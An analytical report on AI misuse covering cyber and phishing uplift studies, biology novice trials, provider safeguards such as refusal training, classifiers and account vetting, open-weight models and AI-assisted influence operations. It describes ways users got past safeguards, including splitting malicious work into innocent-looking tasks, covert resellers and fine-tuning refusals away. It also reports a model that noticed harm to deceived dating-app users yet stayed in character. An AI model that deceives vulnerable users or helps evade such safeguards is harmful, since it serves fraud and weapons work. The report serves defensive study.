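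Anthropic defines uplift as the extra harm done with AI, much as in the formula, and looks for it in speed, scale and depth. It cannot observe what the same attacker would have done without AI, so its view that such campaigns would have needed many skilled operators a year earlier is an informed judgement. That judgement is more convincing for the lone hacker than for ShinyHunters, which was already known for large thefts and would probably have done part of the harm anyway. Anthropic also chose these cases as the most notable it had found and warns that they are not typical.

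*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) examines 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Of the account holders, 67% had used AI to develop malicious software, but only 6.5% had used it to move from machine to machine inside a network they had already entered. Most of them, then, used AI to prepare an attack and either carried out the later steps without it or never reached them.

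Over the year, the share of accounts that Guru and colleagues rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% to 56%. Their score ranks cases for attention rather than predicting damage, so the increase does not by itself show that expected harm rose. They add the threat the person poses, the model's contribution and the impact, so that working malware counts as worrying even if nobody has used it yet. The uplift formula instead multiplies its factors, so an attack with no chance of success scores zero. They also acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the increase, and they could include only accounts whose activity they knew in some detail.

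Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published in September, covers the same kind of activity. According to SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026), the report describes an attacker, probably motivated by money, whose AI agents compromised thousands of login credentials in under six hours and fixed their own technical problems. However, Google had not seen a fully autonomous attack pipeline used against real targets.

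That seems to conflict with Anthropic's account of operations that ran for hours or days with minimal human input. The disagreement is mostly about the word "fully". In Anthropic's cases, people still chose the targets, reviewed the results and turned stolen data into money, and a person directed every step of the operations behind several of the most serious breaches. Long stretches of an attack can now run unattended, but neither company has described a crime that ran unattended from the choice of victim to the payment.

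### Phishing

Researchers can test whether AI makes phishing more effective by sending people deceptive but harmless emails, some written by AI and some not, and comparing how many people click on each kind.

An experiment first released in 2024 and later published in a journal as *Evaluating Large Language Models Ability to Automate* (2026) sent each of 101 people one of four kinds of email. An automated tool gathered public information about each person and used it to personalise the message. Personalised emails from AI alone did exactly as well as those from human experts, and both did far better than generic scam emails. The groups averaged only about 25 people, so these results are rough.

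A much larger field experiment at a university was presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2026. It had 7,741 participants, according to BIFOLD, the Berlin research institute that announced the results. Phishing Tackle, a security vendor, gives the click rate for each approach.

| Kind of email | Click rate, 101 participants | Click rate, university field experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Generic | 12% | 4.1% by hand, 3.7% by AI |
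| Personalised by AI | 54% | 10.0% |
| Personalised by AI with human help | 56% | not tested |
| Personalised by people | 54% | 24.2% |

The rise in click rate from 12% to 54% in the smaller experiment mostly reflects personalisation rather than AI, since the human experts' emails achieved it too. Using AI would save time for a criminal who could already write such emails but wouldn't increase their clicks per message, while a criminal who would otherwise have sent generic emails would get many more.

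The university results are closer to the case of the invented swindler. Emails personalised by AI got fewer than half as many clicks each as those personalised by people, but they cost only about three cents each. At these rates, about 240 automated emails, costing about $7, would get as many clicks as 100 emails personalised by people. The click rate for the latter is uncertain because only 100 people received them, and it could plausibly be anywhere from about 16% to 33%. Even at the top of that range, the automated emails would be far cheaper per click. However, AI did not improve generic phishing, where emails written by people did slightly better.

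In *Engineered Persuasion* (2026), a survey experiment from September, participants judged AI-written emails at four levels of personalisation. They rated the most personal emails 7.6 points more convincing than the least personal on a 100-point scale, a clear but modest gain. The difference between the two lowest levels was small enough to be chance. Participants chose to open the link in 36.9% of 1,436 responses, but that figure shouldn't be compared with the university's 10%, because it records what people said they would do.

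None of these experiments measures money lost. A click comes before any loss, and many people who click will stop at the login page or the payment form.

Evidence suggests that AI may be better than a person, as well as cheaper, at carrying out frauds that take weeks. Gressel and colleagues had 22 participants exchange messages for seven days with what they believed were two people. One was a human operator and the other an AI agent. Participants trusted the agent more, and 46% complied with its request, against 18% for the human. The sample is tiny, and doing a small task for a chat partner is very different from handing over one's savings. But if the result holds up, a swindler could pursue more victims at once, since he would no longer have to conduct the conversations himself. Criminals are already trying something similar, and Anthropic's cases include a network of fake dating apps.

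### Novices in a biology laboratory

Biological attacks are too rare for anyone to estimate how much AI helps attackers by counting them, and one attack could do so much damage that even a small rise in the chance of success would matter. Companies act against accounts that misuse dual-use biology, but nobody can tell from a ban whether the user would have succeeded. Researchers have therefore tested whether AI helps beginners with safe versions of the laboratory work.

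*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial of this kind. In the summer of 2025, the researchers gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to work through five tasks that together model the production of a virus from its genetic sequence. They randomly assigned 76 participants to use the internet without AI, and 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. Participants got goals but no protocols, and the staff who assessed their samples did not know who had used AI.

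Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Chance could easily explain the difference (P = 0.759).

A result like this is weaker evidence of "no effect" than it sounds. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but so few people in either group finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. They later pooled all five tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The effect could therefore be a small disadvantage or a substantial benefit, though probably not a tripling. The AI group also got further at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps they tracked.

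Beginners with AI do much better on biology problems solved at a computer than in the laboratory. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate on such problems as those with only the internet. The obvious explanation for the gap is that laboratory work takes hands-on practice, which no chatbot can supply. Participants in the laboratory trial seem to have felt this, since both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

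Lack of laboratory skill only partly explains why the novices failed. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) re-examined the participants' conversations and notebooks for one of the core tasks, which involved assembling pieces of DNA. Of the 60 people in the AI group who got as far as requesting materials, the original analysis had counted 56 as choosing correctly. According to the notebooks, only 29 had used both the right pieces and the right method in their last attempt, and 12 of those succeeded. Many of the others failed at a step that needed no laboratory skill, and the models had often given them wrong advice.

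Better advice could have doubled the number of successes. Of the 29 people who started with the right materials and method, 12 (41%) succeeded. If all 60 had started that way and succeeded at the same rate, about 25 would have succeeded, twice as many as did. That assumes an optimistic success rate, because people who were misled about the plan may also have been worse at the bench. But Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes and handle badly written questions better. The trial is therefore a poor guide to what a novice could do with a current model, and Hong and colleagues warn against using it as a worst-case estimate.

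The trial is even less informative about experts. A trained biologist already has the laboratory skills and is more likely to notice bad advice, so AI would help at different points. In reflections published by METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, one of the trial's senior authors stresses that it tested only one threat, a novice using AI to do laboratory work they otherwise couldn't. Studies of expert teams attempting something new would be much harder to run, because experts are difficult to recruit and success is difficult to define.

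The trial also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, so success at its tasks does not show that someone could carry out an attack. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters predicted that if a future version of the trial found a fivefold uplift, a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely. They apparently expected other steps to hold back most would-be attackers. A doubling would still be alarming, given how much damage an outbreak could do.

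### Cheaper crimes or one-person teams

One view is that AI mostly makes old crimes cheaper. Anthropic partly supports this, writing that none of the cyber operations in its September report depended on an entirely new technique and that the economics had changed. The phishing experiments also fit, since AI did no better than skilled people but cost less. SecurityBrief Asia reports Google's assessment that the threat is developing gradually. On this view, the familiar defences remain the right ones, but organisations need to apply them faster and more widely.

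The rival view is that AI lets one person do what once took a team. The lone hacker with 42 targets is the best evidence for it. Guru and colleagues add that an attacker's technical skill was only weakly correlated (0.28) with the rest of their risk score, so an unskilled user is not necessarily harmless. There are also signs that AI provides more than extra labour. Finding previously unknown software flaws used to be specialist work, but earlier in 2026 Google found an attacker with a working exploit for one, which it believes the attacker developed with AI. Google may have caught the exploit before it was widely used.

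Some of the evidence for the claim that beginners gain most from AI is weaker than it looks. Anthropic identified two members of one Chinese-speaking espionage group as undergraduates, but they were studying computing and one had interned at a security company, so the case is weak evidence that amateurs can now do the work of a state agency. AI also didn't consistently favour weaker attackers in Murray and colleagues' models, which counts against that claim.

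For data theft and fraud, the two views describe much the same change. A criminal team differed from an individual largely in how much labour it could do, such as reading through stolen files, writing tools and keeping up conversations. When that labour becomes cheap enough, one person can afford a team's worth of it. The "old crimes" view is right about the techniques but underrates how many more people can now use them, and against whom. In biology, cheap labour hasn't yet removed the main obstacles, at least for novices with 2025 models.

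The choice of victims may change most. Small firms used to have some protection because a tailored attack took a skilled person an afternoon, and they were not worth that much of a thief's time. Now that a tailored email costs three cents, they are worth trying to attack.

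## Safeguards in the model and on the account

A company that runs a model for its customers handles every request they make, so it has a chance to stop a swindler's 5,000 letters before any reach a bookkeeper. The provider has seven main safeguards against misuse: usage rules, training the model to refuse, classifiers that screen requests and answers, monitoring of accounts over time, bans, identity checks, and access reserved for vetted users. Refusals and classifiers rely mostly on the text of a conversation, while the last four safeguards use what the provider knows about the customer. Providers also watermark some output, which helps people recognise it afterwards but doesn't limit what a user can make.

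### Rules and refusals

Usage rules list what customers may not do with a model. They deter customers who have something to lose and give the provider grounds for closing an account, but the provider needs other means to detect violations. Often the provider can't prove that a customer broke the rule about the harm, but can prove that the customer broke a different one. For example, when Anthropic closed the accounts of researchers who had used Claude to work on venoms and toxins, it cited its rule on which countries it serves.

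A developer trains a model to refuse by fine-tuning it, which means adjusting its parameters with a fairly small set of examples, until it declines the kinds of requests the rules forbid. Whether the trained model refuses a request depends on the conversation, including any instructions from the business that built the product. Refusal training works best on plainly malicious requests. Anthropic found that Claude refused nine out of ten such requests from an Iranian group building spying software, but performed less consistently when the group broke the work into smaller, innocent-looking tasks.

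A dating-app studio in China got around refusals without asking for anything that looked harmful. It ran more than 20 apps that it advertised as fully human, and used Claude to play many of the people on them. Over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 invented personas talked to at least 25,000 people. The studio's instructions looked like those for an ordinary role-play product, and no single exchange showed that the customers were being deceived for money. That explains most of the failure, but in a few of the conversations Anthropic sampled, the model's reasoning did mention the harm, sometimes when a customer had disclosed a serious illness, and the model stayed in character anyway.

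### Classifiers

A classifier is a separate program, usually a smaller AI model, that sorts text into allowed and harmful. Because it is separate, the developer can retrain it without changing the main model. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, the public version of a more restricted model called Mythos 5, depends heavily on classifiers. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, the classifiers check every request and everything else the model reads, such as files and search results. A user can therefore trigger a block with a document that somebody else wrote.

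A blocked request usually triggers a "fallback", in which a weaker model answers instead. Biology requests go to Claude Opus 5 and requests about hacking techniques go to Opus 4.8. The user gets a notice and can edit the question. A fallback is milder than a refusal, so Anthropic can use it more often.

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company sets the boundary of what its classifier blocks. Staff write rules for what is in and out of scope, produce training examples from those rules, and train the classifier on them. They deliberately make the boundary too wide, so that it covers clearly harmful requests, dual-use requests, and a safety margin of requests that are very probably harmless. At launch the margin was so wide that the classifier blocked almost all biology. Waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks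 or months, so Anthropic released the model and accepted the complaints.

In August 2026 it narrowed the margin, and biology fallbacks fell by about 85% in its tests. People asking about their lab results or studying for an exam should now get an answer from Fable 5, but a virologist still won't. The announcement has no figure for how many harmful requests the classifier misses, so an outsider can't tell whether, or by how much, the change reduced safety.

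### Why most flags are false

Even an accurate classifier mostly flags harmless conversations when malicious ones are rare. Suppose 1,000 of a provider's 100 million conversations are malicious, and its classifier catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. It would flag 950 malicious conversations and about 100,000 harmless ones.

| | Malicious | Harmless | All conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
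| Flagged | 950 | 99,999 | 100,949 |
| Not flagged | 50 | 99,899,001 | 99,899,051 |
| Total | 1,000 | 99,999,000 | 100,000,000 |

Fewer than 1% of the flagged conversations are malicious, or about one in 106. In general,

share of flags that are correct = (b × c) / (b × c + (1 − b) × f),

where b is the share of conversations that are malicious (the base rate), c is the share of those that the classifier catches, and f is the false-positive rate. Raising c from 95% to 100% would barely change the result. For half the flags to be correct, f would have to fall from one in 1,000 to about one in 105,000.

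The flags are still useful, because they raise the chance that a conversation is malicious from one in 100,000 to one in 106. But they are hard to act on. If the provider banned every flagged customer, it would ban about 105 harmless customers for each malicious one. If staff spent five minutes on each flagged conversation, they would need about 8,400 hours, which is more than four years of full-time work for one person. 100 million conversations is not a large number for a popular service. Rescorla cites a report that OpenAI was serving over two billion queries a day in 2025. At the same false-positive rate, that would produce about two million false flags every day.

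Providers can do better by adding a second, slower check. If it kept 90% of the malicious conversations that reached it and only 1% of the harmless ones, staff would have 855 malicious and about 1,000 harmless conversations to review, a manageable number of which nearly half would be malicious. The 1% figure is optimistic, because harmless conversations flagged by the first check are probably more likely to be flagged by the second. The second check would also miss 95 malicious conversations, bringing the total missed to 145 of the 1,000.

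The acceptable false-positive rate therefore depends on what a flag does to the customer and how bad a miss would be. Sending 105 students to a slightly weaker model is well worth it to interrupt one person who is trying to make a biological weapon. The same tradeoff is much harder to justify for phishing, since a scammer whose message triggers a block can rewrite it or use another service.

### Watching accounts, closing them and checking who owns them

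A swindler posing as a timber merchant might ask for a reminder on Monday and a German translation on Thursday, and each request would look ordinary. Someone reading his whole account might notice that he has no timber business. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, argue that judging an account is far easier than judging a query, because an analyst may have hundreds of requests to examine and can sometimes match them to an attack that has already happened. The analyst can also take time to decide, whereas a classifier has to act before the answer appears.

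Because monitoring has to wait for that evidence, it often comes too late. Anthropic found that one subscriber had used Claude to build a surveillance platform for Mali's state intelligence service, covering about 25 million SIM cards. Anthropic closed the account, but the finished platform ran on local computers with a local model, so the ban stopped further development but not the surveillance.

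Monitoring also fails when one person's work is spread over several accounts or when many people share one. Anthropic linked nine accounts to a group of Russian freelancers who were building software for attack drones, and eight of the nine had done only ordinary freelance work. In another case, an apparent single customer was a reseller passing on requests from more than a dozen unrelated people, so an analyst who read the account as one person's history would have misunderstood all of them.

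Privacy is another limit, because some business customers have contracts under which the provider keeps no record of their prompts or answers, leaving analysts nothing to review. For Fable 5, Anthropic requires every user to accept 30 days' storage. This helps investigators but is a drawback for honest customers with confidential material. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that some independent testers withheld their private test questions from the model because of this requirement.

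How well a ban stops someone depends on how easily they can open another account. In May 2026 Anthropic shut down a service that was giving researchers in unsupported countries covert access to Claude. The operator was back within days, and within weeks was using new subscriptions under new identities. Bans probably work better on casual offenders, who have no spare identities and might worry about prosecution. They can also affect the wrong person, such as a customer whose API key a thief has been using.

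Identity checks are meant to keep banned customers from returning. The provider uses evidence such as a payment card, an official document or the location of a connection to check whether customers are who they claim to be and are somewhere it does business. Stolen cards and false identities defeat the weaker checks, and a reseller can pass with genuine documents and then give other people access. Stricter checks would stop more of this but would also turn away some honest people who lack the right documents or don't want to share them with the provider. Even a perfect check establishes only who someone is, so a swindler with no criminal record can pass it under his own name.

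### What a request leaves out

All these measures are limited because the harmful part of a misuse is often outside the model's inputs and outputs. Narayanan and Kapoor base their argument on this. A phishing email may mention an urgent deadline and ask the reader to open an attachment. The malicious part is the attachment, which the model that wrote the email never received. To be sure of stopping phishing emails, a developer would have to stop the model from writing emails.

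They apply the same reasoning to propaganda. Even a model that never wrote a false sentence could accurately summarise real news stories for a propagandist, who would add the misleading context later. They cite research in which true but misleading posts increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false ones did, so this kind of propaganda may be the more damaging. Better protection against jailbreaks wouldn't help in either case, because the user never has to break a safeguard. They conclude that defences against misuse should mostly be outside the model, at the places where attackers use its output.

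Hoffmann describes the same problem from the developer's side, as a trade-off between use and misuse. She adds computer code to the example of emails, since a guardrail against malicious software can make a model worse at writing harmless programs. She writes that, with current methods, a system nobody could ever misuse would often be "barely useful" for anything else.

*Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) points out that traditional safety engineering assesses a system in the setting where people will use it. Engineers judge a self-driving car, for example, against particular roads, speed limits and weather. The paper calls this "downstream" safety. Work on large language models has mostly been "upstream", meaning that researchers assess a model's possible behavior before they know where it will be used.

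Rescorla argues for downstream safeguards in 2026, less because models lack context than because attackers have alternatives. He considers guardrails on hosted models modestly effective, but sophisticated users can switch to open-weight models. He would therefore put more effort into limiting the consequences of misuse, for example by restricting the materials needed to make a weapon. Banks, email services and platforms have their own ways of limiting those consequences.

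Narayanan and Kapoor allow some exceptions, such as sexual images of children, which a model should refuse to produce because they are harmful whatever anyone does with them. They first listed nonconsensual sexual images of adults as another exception, but withdrew it when a reader objected that a model can't determine whether the person pictured consented. They added that many developers refuse to generate any nudes, and called this a reasonable tradeoff.

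A provider that can't separate good uses from bad ones can still block both, and whether it should depends on how much the good uses are worth. Blocking all emails would be absurd, but most users would lose very little if the provider blocked all nudes. *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply from May 2024, argues that some safeguards belong in the model and others in the product or its surroundings, and that a blanket rule either way is unhelpful. That seems right, and it makes dual-use biology the hard case, because both the harm from misuse and the value of honest use are very large there.

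One premise of the 2024 essay also looks weaker now. The essay said that a model's answers added little because information on making pathogens was readily available online. Anthropic's 2026 assessment is that Fable 5 outperforms experts on some highly complex biological tasks and could give a malicious user capabilities that they "could not find anywhere else". If so, refusing matters more than it did, although the model is still no better able to identify who is asking.

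### Five cases from biology

Anthropic's September report describes five groups of researchers whose use of Claude could have supported the development of biological weapons. Anthropic classifies the cases as "biological misuse" but doesn't say that any of these people meant harm. They were working scientists, and Anthropic established that they had evaded its access controls. Without evidence of intent, none of the five is a proven case of misuse, but they are much better evidence of how safeguards operate when nobody can tell whether a user means harm.

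In the first case, the biology classifier blocked every exchange about a grant application for work on the chikungunya virus. A military institute was to carry out the proposed gain-of-function research, which alters an organism to give it a new or stronger property. The request came through a covert service used by dozens of life scientists. The service's developer later used a competitor's more permissive model for questions that Claude would refuse. Claude also continued to help edit the project's papers. The classifier therefore kept Anthropic's strongest help away from the dangerous part of the work, but the researchers could take those questions to another model.

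In the second case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks to plan experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Classifiers on the stronger models confined this work to Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, which were among the weakest models Anthropic offered. Anthropic judged that their contribution was mostly clerical and much smaller than a better model's would have been. This is the best evidence in the report that a safeguard on a model can reduce uplift even when it fails to stop the user. Anthropic has an obvious interest in finding that its safeguards work, but its judgement fits what those older models could do.

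The other three projects passed. A customer of a reseller used Opus 5 to write a complete grant application on orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox, in about an hour. The stated aim was to weaken these viruses by studying how they evade the immune system, but the same knowledge could help someone preserve or strengthen their ability to do so. Another researcher built a catalogue of venom molecules and a system for designing new ones. The stated goal was to develop painkillers, but some of the molecules cause paralysis. The last researcher redesigned toxins for a national research programme and had Claude help write progress reports that were deliberately vague about which toxins were involved.

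The two toxin projects went through largely unhindered, which Anthropic says was by design. It had built the classifier to keep beginners from learning how to make known weapons that could cause a catastrophe, whereas these projects were expert work on new molecules. Widening the classifier to cover such work would also have blocked drug development. The blood-pressure drug captopril, for example, came from research on snake venom.

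The cases support both sides of the argument about models. The first two show that blocking by topic can work without any knowledge of the user's intentions, but the other three show that this approach quickly becomes inadequate when the topic is also valuable to honest scientists.

### Access for vetted users

Anthropic concludes that the only safe way to offer the strongest biological capabilities is through programmes for trusted users. If a request's wording doesn't reveal its purpose, the provider needs evidence from outside the conversation, such as who the person is and which institution employs them. It also needs a record of use to check whether the trust was justified.

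If vetting succeeds, malicious requests will be even rarer among approved users than among the public, so an even larger share of the classifier's flags will be false. The provider can then justify loosening the classifier for this group, which is the purpose of vetting. Anthropic has opened a Life Sciences Verification Program that gives approved professionals access to several models, including Mythos, with more permissive safeguards for biology. It has a similar programme for people who defend computer systems, for use with Opus.

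The restrictions disadvantage everyone outside these programmes. Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists*, from August 2026, confirmed that biology and chemistry researchers were limited to Opus models for the time being. The company was setting up an access programme for its stronger models with the US government and had enrolled the first participants. Its help page for the later Fable 5.2 still advised against using Fable models for professional biology or drug development. A scientist working on a vaccine therefore has to work more slowly with a weaker model, or apply for access and wait. Anthropic also charges for biology requests that its classifier stops before any answer appears, to make coordinated attacks on its safeguards more expensive.

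The burden probably falls hardest on people whose work is legitimate but difficult to verify, such as independent researchers, new companies and scientists in countries that Anthropic doesn't serve. A well-known university can vouch for its staff much more easily.

Vetting might also let in the wrong people. Several of the researchers in the five cases had credible institutional backing and would have looked respectable on an application. Anthropic cites the Soviet Biopreparat programme, in which thousands of scientists helped develop biological weapons, most of them believing they were doing basic or defensive research. Researchers like that could answer questions about their intentions honestly and still pass. A vetting programme therefore has to judge institutions and governments as well as individuals, and an AI company has no special expertise in that. This is why Anthropic's decision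 to involve the US government makes sense, but it also means that access to a scientific tool may come to depend on foreign policy.

### How developers and governments test safeguards

A provider can publish a long list of safeguards without showing that they are good enough. In *Principles for Evaluating Misuse Safeguards of Frontier AI Systems* (2025), the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, asks developers to start by stating what their safeguards must achieve, since sufficiency can only be judged against a requirement. Developers then describe the safeguards, gather evidence that they meet the requirement, plan how to reassess them after release, and use all of this to explain why the risk is acceptable.

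The written argument at the end of such a process is called a safety case, a term from industries such as nuclear power. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) works through one for an imaginary company. The company pays experts to attack its safeguards and measures how much effort they need to get harmful help. It feeds the result into a model of uplift, which estimates how many real attackers would give up at that level of effort and how much harm the rest would do. If the estimate rises above an agreed limit after release, perhaps because someone has found an easier way past the safeguards, the company has to respond.

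This method's advantage is that no safeguard has to be perfect. Its weakest step is estimating how attackers behave. Hired testers can show that a bypass takes 50 hours, but not how many criminals would spend that long on it, and there is almost no data on this for rare and catastrophic harms.

NIST's voluntary draft guidelines AI 800-1, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, cover more of a model's life. The second draft, from January 2025, advises developers to estimate misuse risk before releasing a model, release it only if they can manage that risk, and monitor for misuse afterwards. It also advises them to compare the risk with what people can already do using existing tools. The guidelines address model theft as well, since someone who copies the parameters can run the model without the provider's classifiers and account checks.

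Companies may be reluctant to test their own models thoroughly for misuse. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that a developer can train away a dangerous answer, but may have no fix if it finds that the model is useful for an entire criminal operation, and will have to admit this when it releases the model. They would have outsiders do this testing, to warn defenders about what attackers will soon be able to do.

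Safeguards have become a new obstacle for outside testers. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, several independent organisations couldn't fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some of their test questions or passed them to a weaker model. Their results describe the product the public gets, but they don't show what the underlying model could do for someone who got past the safeguards, which a safety case also needs to cover.

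### Open-weight models

Most of these safeguards depend on the provider running the model, so classifiers, monitoring and bans do not apply to someone who runs an open-weight model privately. Refusal training stays in the model because it is part of the parameters, but Rescorla reports that users can train it away with little loss of ability and that uncensored versions of popular models are already widely available. Usage rules still apply as licence terms, but a swindler will ignore them.

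Publishing a model's weights is also permanent. A provider that discovers a weakness in a hosted model can change the model for every user the same day, but nobody can recall a file that thousands of people have copied. A model that resists tampering at release may no longer do so a year later, when tampering techniques have improved.

Restricting open-weight models would do little about those already in circulation. It would also take open-weight models away from honest users, who may choose them to save money or to keep their data on their own computers. A company that hosts an open-weight model for paying customers can still monitor their accounts, as any other provider can. Narayanan and Kapoor propose requiring every host, of open and closed models alike, to meet standards for monitoring and reporting misuse.

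In 2024, Narayanan and Kapoor reported that open models added little risk in automated searches for software flaws but substantial risk in the creation of nonconsensual sexual images. Their judgement about software flaws now looks out of date. Rescorla cites 2026 research in which open-weight models showed hacking abilities similar to those that providers of hosted models try to restrict.

Distillation, in which one developer trains its own model on the answers of another developer's model, can also bypass the safeguards on closed models. Anthropic says it has disrupted unauthorised distillation campaigns by seven Chinese laboratories. In Anthropic's own experiments, a distilled model could gain dangerous abilities in biology or hacking even when the copied answers contained little about those subjects. The original model's safeguards don't transfer with these abilities. Anthropic has a commercial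 reason to object to being copied, but the technical point holds regardless of its motives.

Safeguards on the best hosted models do little to stop the timber swindler, because he only needs a free model that writes a decent business letter. They matter more where only the strongest models are useful, as may be true of some work in biology. According to Rescorla, the best Chinese models, which include the leading open-weight ones, have historically been six months to a year behind the best closed models, though the gap has narrowed on some tasks. A safeguard that worked perfectly on a closed model would therefore keep a new capability from a determined and well-equipped attacker for about that long, and governments and laboratories could use the time to prepare defences.

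## How AI outputs are passed off as something they are not

Misrepresentation means making a false claim about an output, and the harm usually comes from people believing the claim. Because the claim tends to come after the model has produced the output, refusals and classifiers may have nothing to block, as with the invented recording of a village dance.

A request may give a model little reason to refuse when the deception lies only in who claims to be sending the message. OpenAI shut down an operation that was harassing Chinese political commentators. ChatGPT refused to write personal attacks on one of them, but the operators also asked for messages encouraging a former Chinese police officer to talk about failures of US policy. Plenty of real people send messages like that, whereas these operators were posing online as Chinese immigrants, students and mothers living in the United States.

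The word "deepfake" often does not distinguish an AI output from the claim made about it. *What Exactly is a Deepfake?*, a 2025 review of how researchers define the term, includes many definitions that require deception and others that also cover uses such as entertainment. A face swap in a comedy sketch is therefore a deepfake under only some of them. Describing the output and the claim separately avoids this ambiguity and shows which of them a safeguard could act on.

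### A generated image shown as a photograph

In May 2023 a generated picture of smoke beside the Pentagon spread on Twitter as news of an explosion. US share prices dipped for a few minutes, and the local fire department said there had been no explosion. *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) lists the fake bombing among the problematic political uses of generated media. Illustrators and film-makers also need pictures of smoke beside large office buildings, so developers have no obvious reason to make an image generator refuse such requests. The people who posted the picture added the claim that an explosion had just happened.

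Real footage can also mislead when its caption is false. *Beyond Credibility*, an experiment with 802 participants, presented the same false message about one politician in a deepfake, a crude edit, and genuine footage placed in a false context. Participants found the deepfake and the crude edit hard to believe, yet both left them with a false belief, and the deepfake also lowered their opinion of the politician. People can apparently doubt a clip and still absorb its message, so exposing the false claim about its origin may not undo all the harm.

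### A text given a human author

OpenAI's October 2026 report *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* describes two influence operations that hid behind invented people. OpenAI named the Russian one "Dark Clark" after Mia Clark, the fictitious head of a body called the Social Research Center. It named the Iranian one "Bogus Bylines".

| | Dark Clark | Bogus Bylines |
|---|---|---|
| Operators | Apparently in Russia, with signs of a link to Politology, a reported successor to the Wagner Group's influence operations | Apparently in Iran, and similar to a campaign for hire |
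| False front | An independent research centre in Latin America | Seven journalists, most of them supposedly American |
| Uses of ChatGPT | Internal reports, fake leaked documents, scripts for audio clips | Polishing articles, pitches to editors, internal reports, social media comments |
| Visible reach | Fact-checks, official denials and a reaction from a member of the European Parliament | Almost 100 articles in about a dozen outlets |
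| OpenAI's impact rating, from 1 to 6 | 5 | 4 |

The research centre said it studied the Indian diaspora in Latin America. According to *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026), the centre hired local people who did genuine research and apparently didn't know that Russians controlled it. They produced much of what the centre published, so checking its articles for machine-written text would not have revealed the deception about who ran it.

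The Russian operators used ChatGPT mostly for office work. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) describes reports to unnamed superiors in which the operators sometimes claimed credit for events they had not caused. Such reports are a poor measure of success, so OpenAI looked for outside reactions.

It found several. During protests in Bolivia in May, the group released a fake recording of a water company employee saying that the government was about to shut off the supply to La Paz, which the government denied. The operators also claimed to have posed as a Peruvian education authority and tricked schools into holding activities about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a nationalist leader whose movement sided with the Nazis. A Peruvian outlet reported that one such event took place. After a Polish news report about it, a far-right Polish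 member of the European Parliament suggested banning entry to people who professed support for Bandera.

Few of the campaigns OpenAI tracks score above 1 or 2 for impact, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (2026), so a 5 and a 4 are unusually high. But the ratings reflect how far a campaign reached a wider audience, and a government may deny a rumour that hardly anyone believed. They are also weak evidence of how much AI contributed. Impersonating an education authority doesn't require a chatbot, and OpenAI thought both operations closely resembled older ones, with AI making some of the work easier.

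AI probably mattered more to the Iranian operation. According to Iran Journal's *Erfundene Journalisten* (2026), the operators wrote their prompts in Persian and used ChatGPT to revise their articles and write the covering letters to editors. *Iran's Borrowed Faces* (Mina, 2026) reports that a small Florida newspaper ran a column by one of the invented authors, Ervin B. Hoskins. The UK-based Middle East Monitor published at least 21 articles by four of the invented authors. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that a few years ago a similar Iranian operation would have struggled much more to produce English that legitimate outlets would print.

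Some of these placements are less impressive than they look. Hoskins's posts on the US site Daily Kos appeared in a section where anyone can publish without staff review. One outlet had nearly 2 million Facebook followers, but nobody has reported how many of them read the articles. The operation's own social media comments attracted few likes or replies.

In 2024 OpenAI's Ben Nimmo said that AI helped propagandists produce content but didn't solve their main problem, which was getting it in front of people in a credible way (Michigan Public, 2024). One solution is to invent a journalist, because her articles gain the readership and reputation of any newspaper that publishes them.

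The most important lie was probably about the journalists' independence. PsyPost describes a survey experiment by Isabel Gallegos and colleagues in which labelling political messages as AI-generated did not stop people from believing them. If readers care so little whether a machine wrote an argument, a truthful note that ChatGPT had edited Hoskins's column would still have left them deceived about who was behind it.

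Other operations have used parts of the same method. In August 2026, OpenAI banned accounts it traced to Russia that were promoting the International Burke Institute, a self-described expert community in Israel. The institute's academic research was misattributed, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026). The practice extends beyond foreign governments. Tom's Hardware reports that The Wire by Acutus, a news site it links to an OpenAI super PAC (a political spending group), used bots with fake reporters' names to collect quotes from real people.

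### A voice or face presented as a particular person's

Unlike a written article, a cloned voice can suggest a false speaker without a caption, because listeners may recognize the voice. The Dark Clark operators released fake audio of Ukraine's consul in Ecuador insulting Ecuadorians, and in March 2022 a fake video showed Ukraine's president calling for surrender to Russia. Because both clips imitated real people, a consent check could have stopped a tool from making them.

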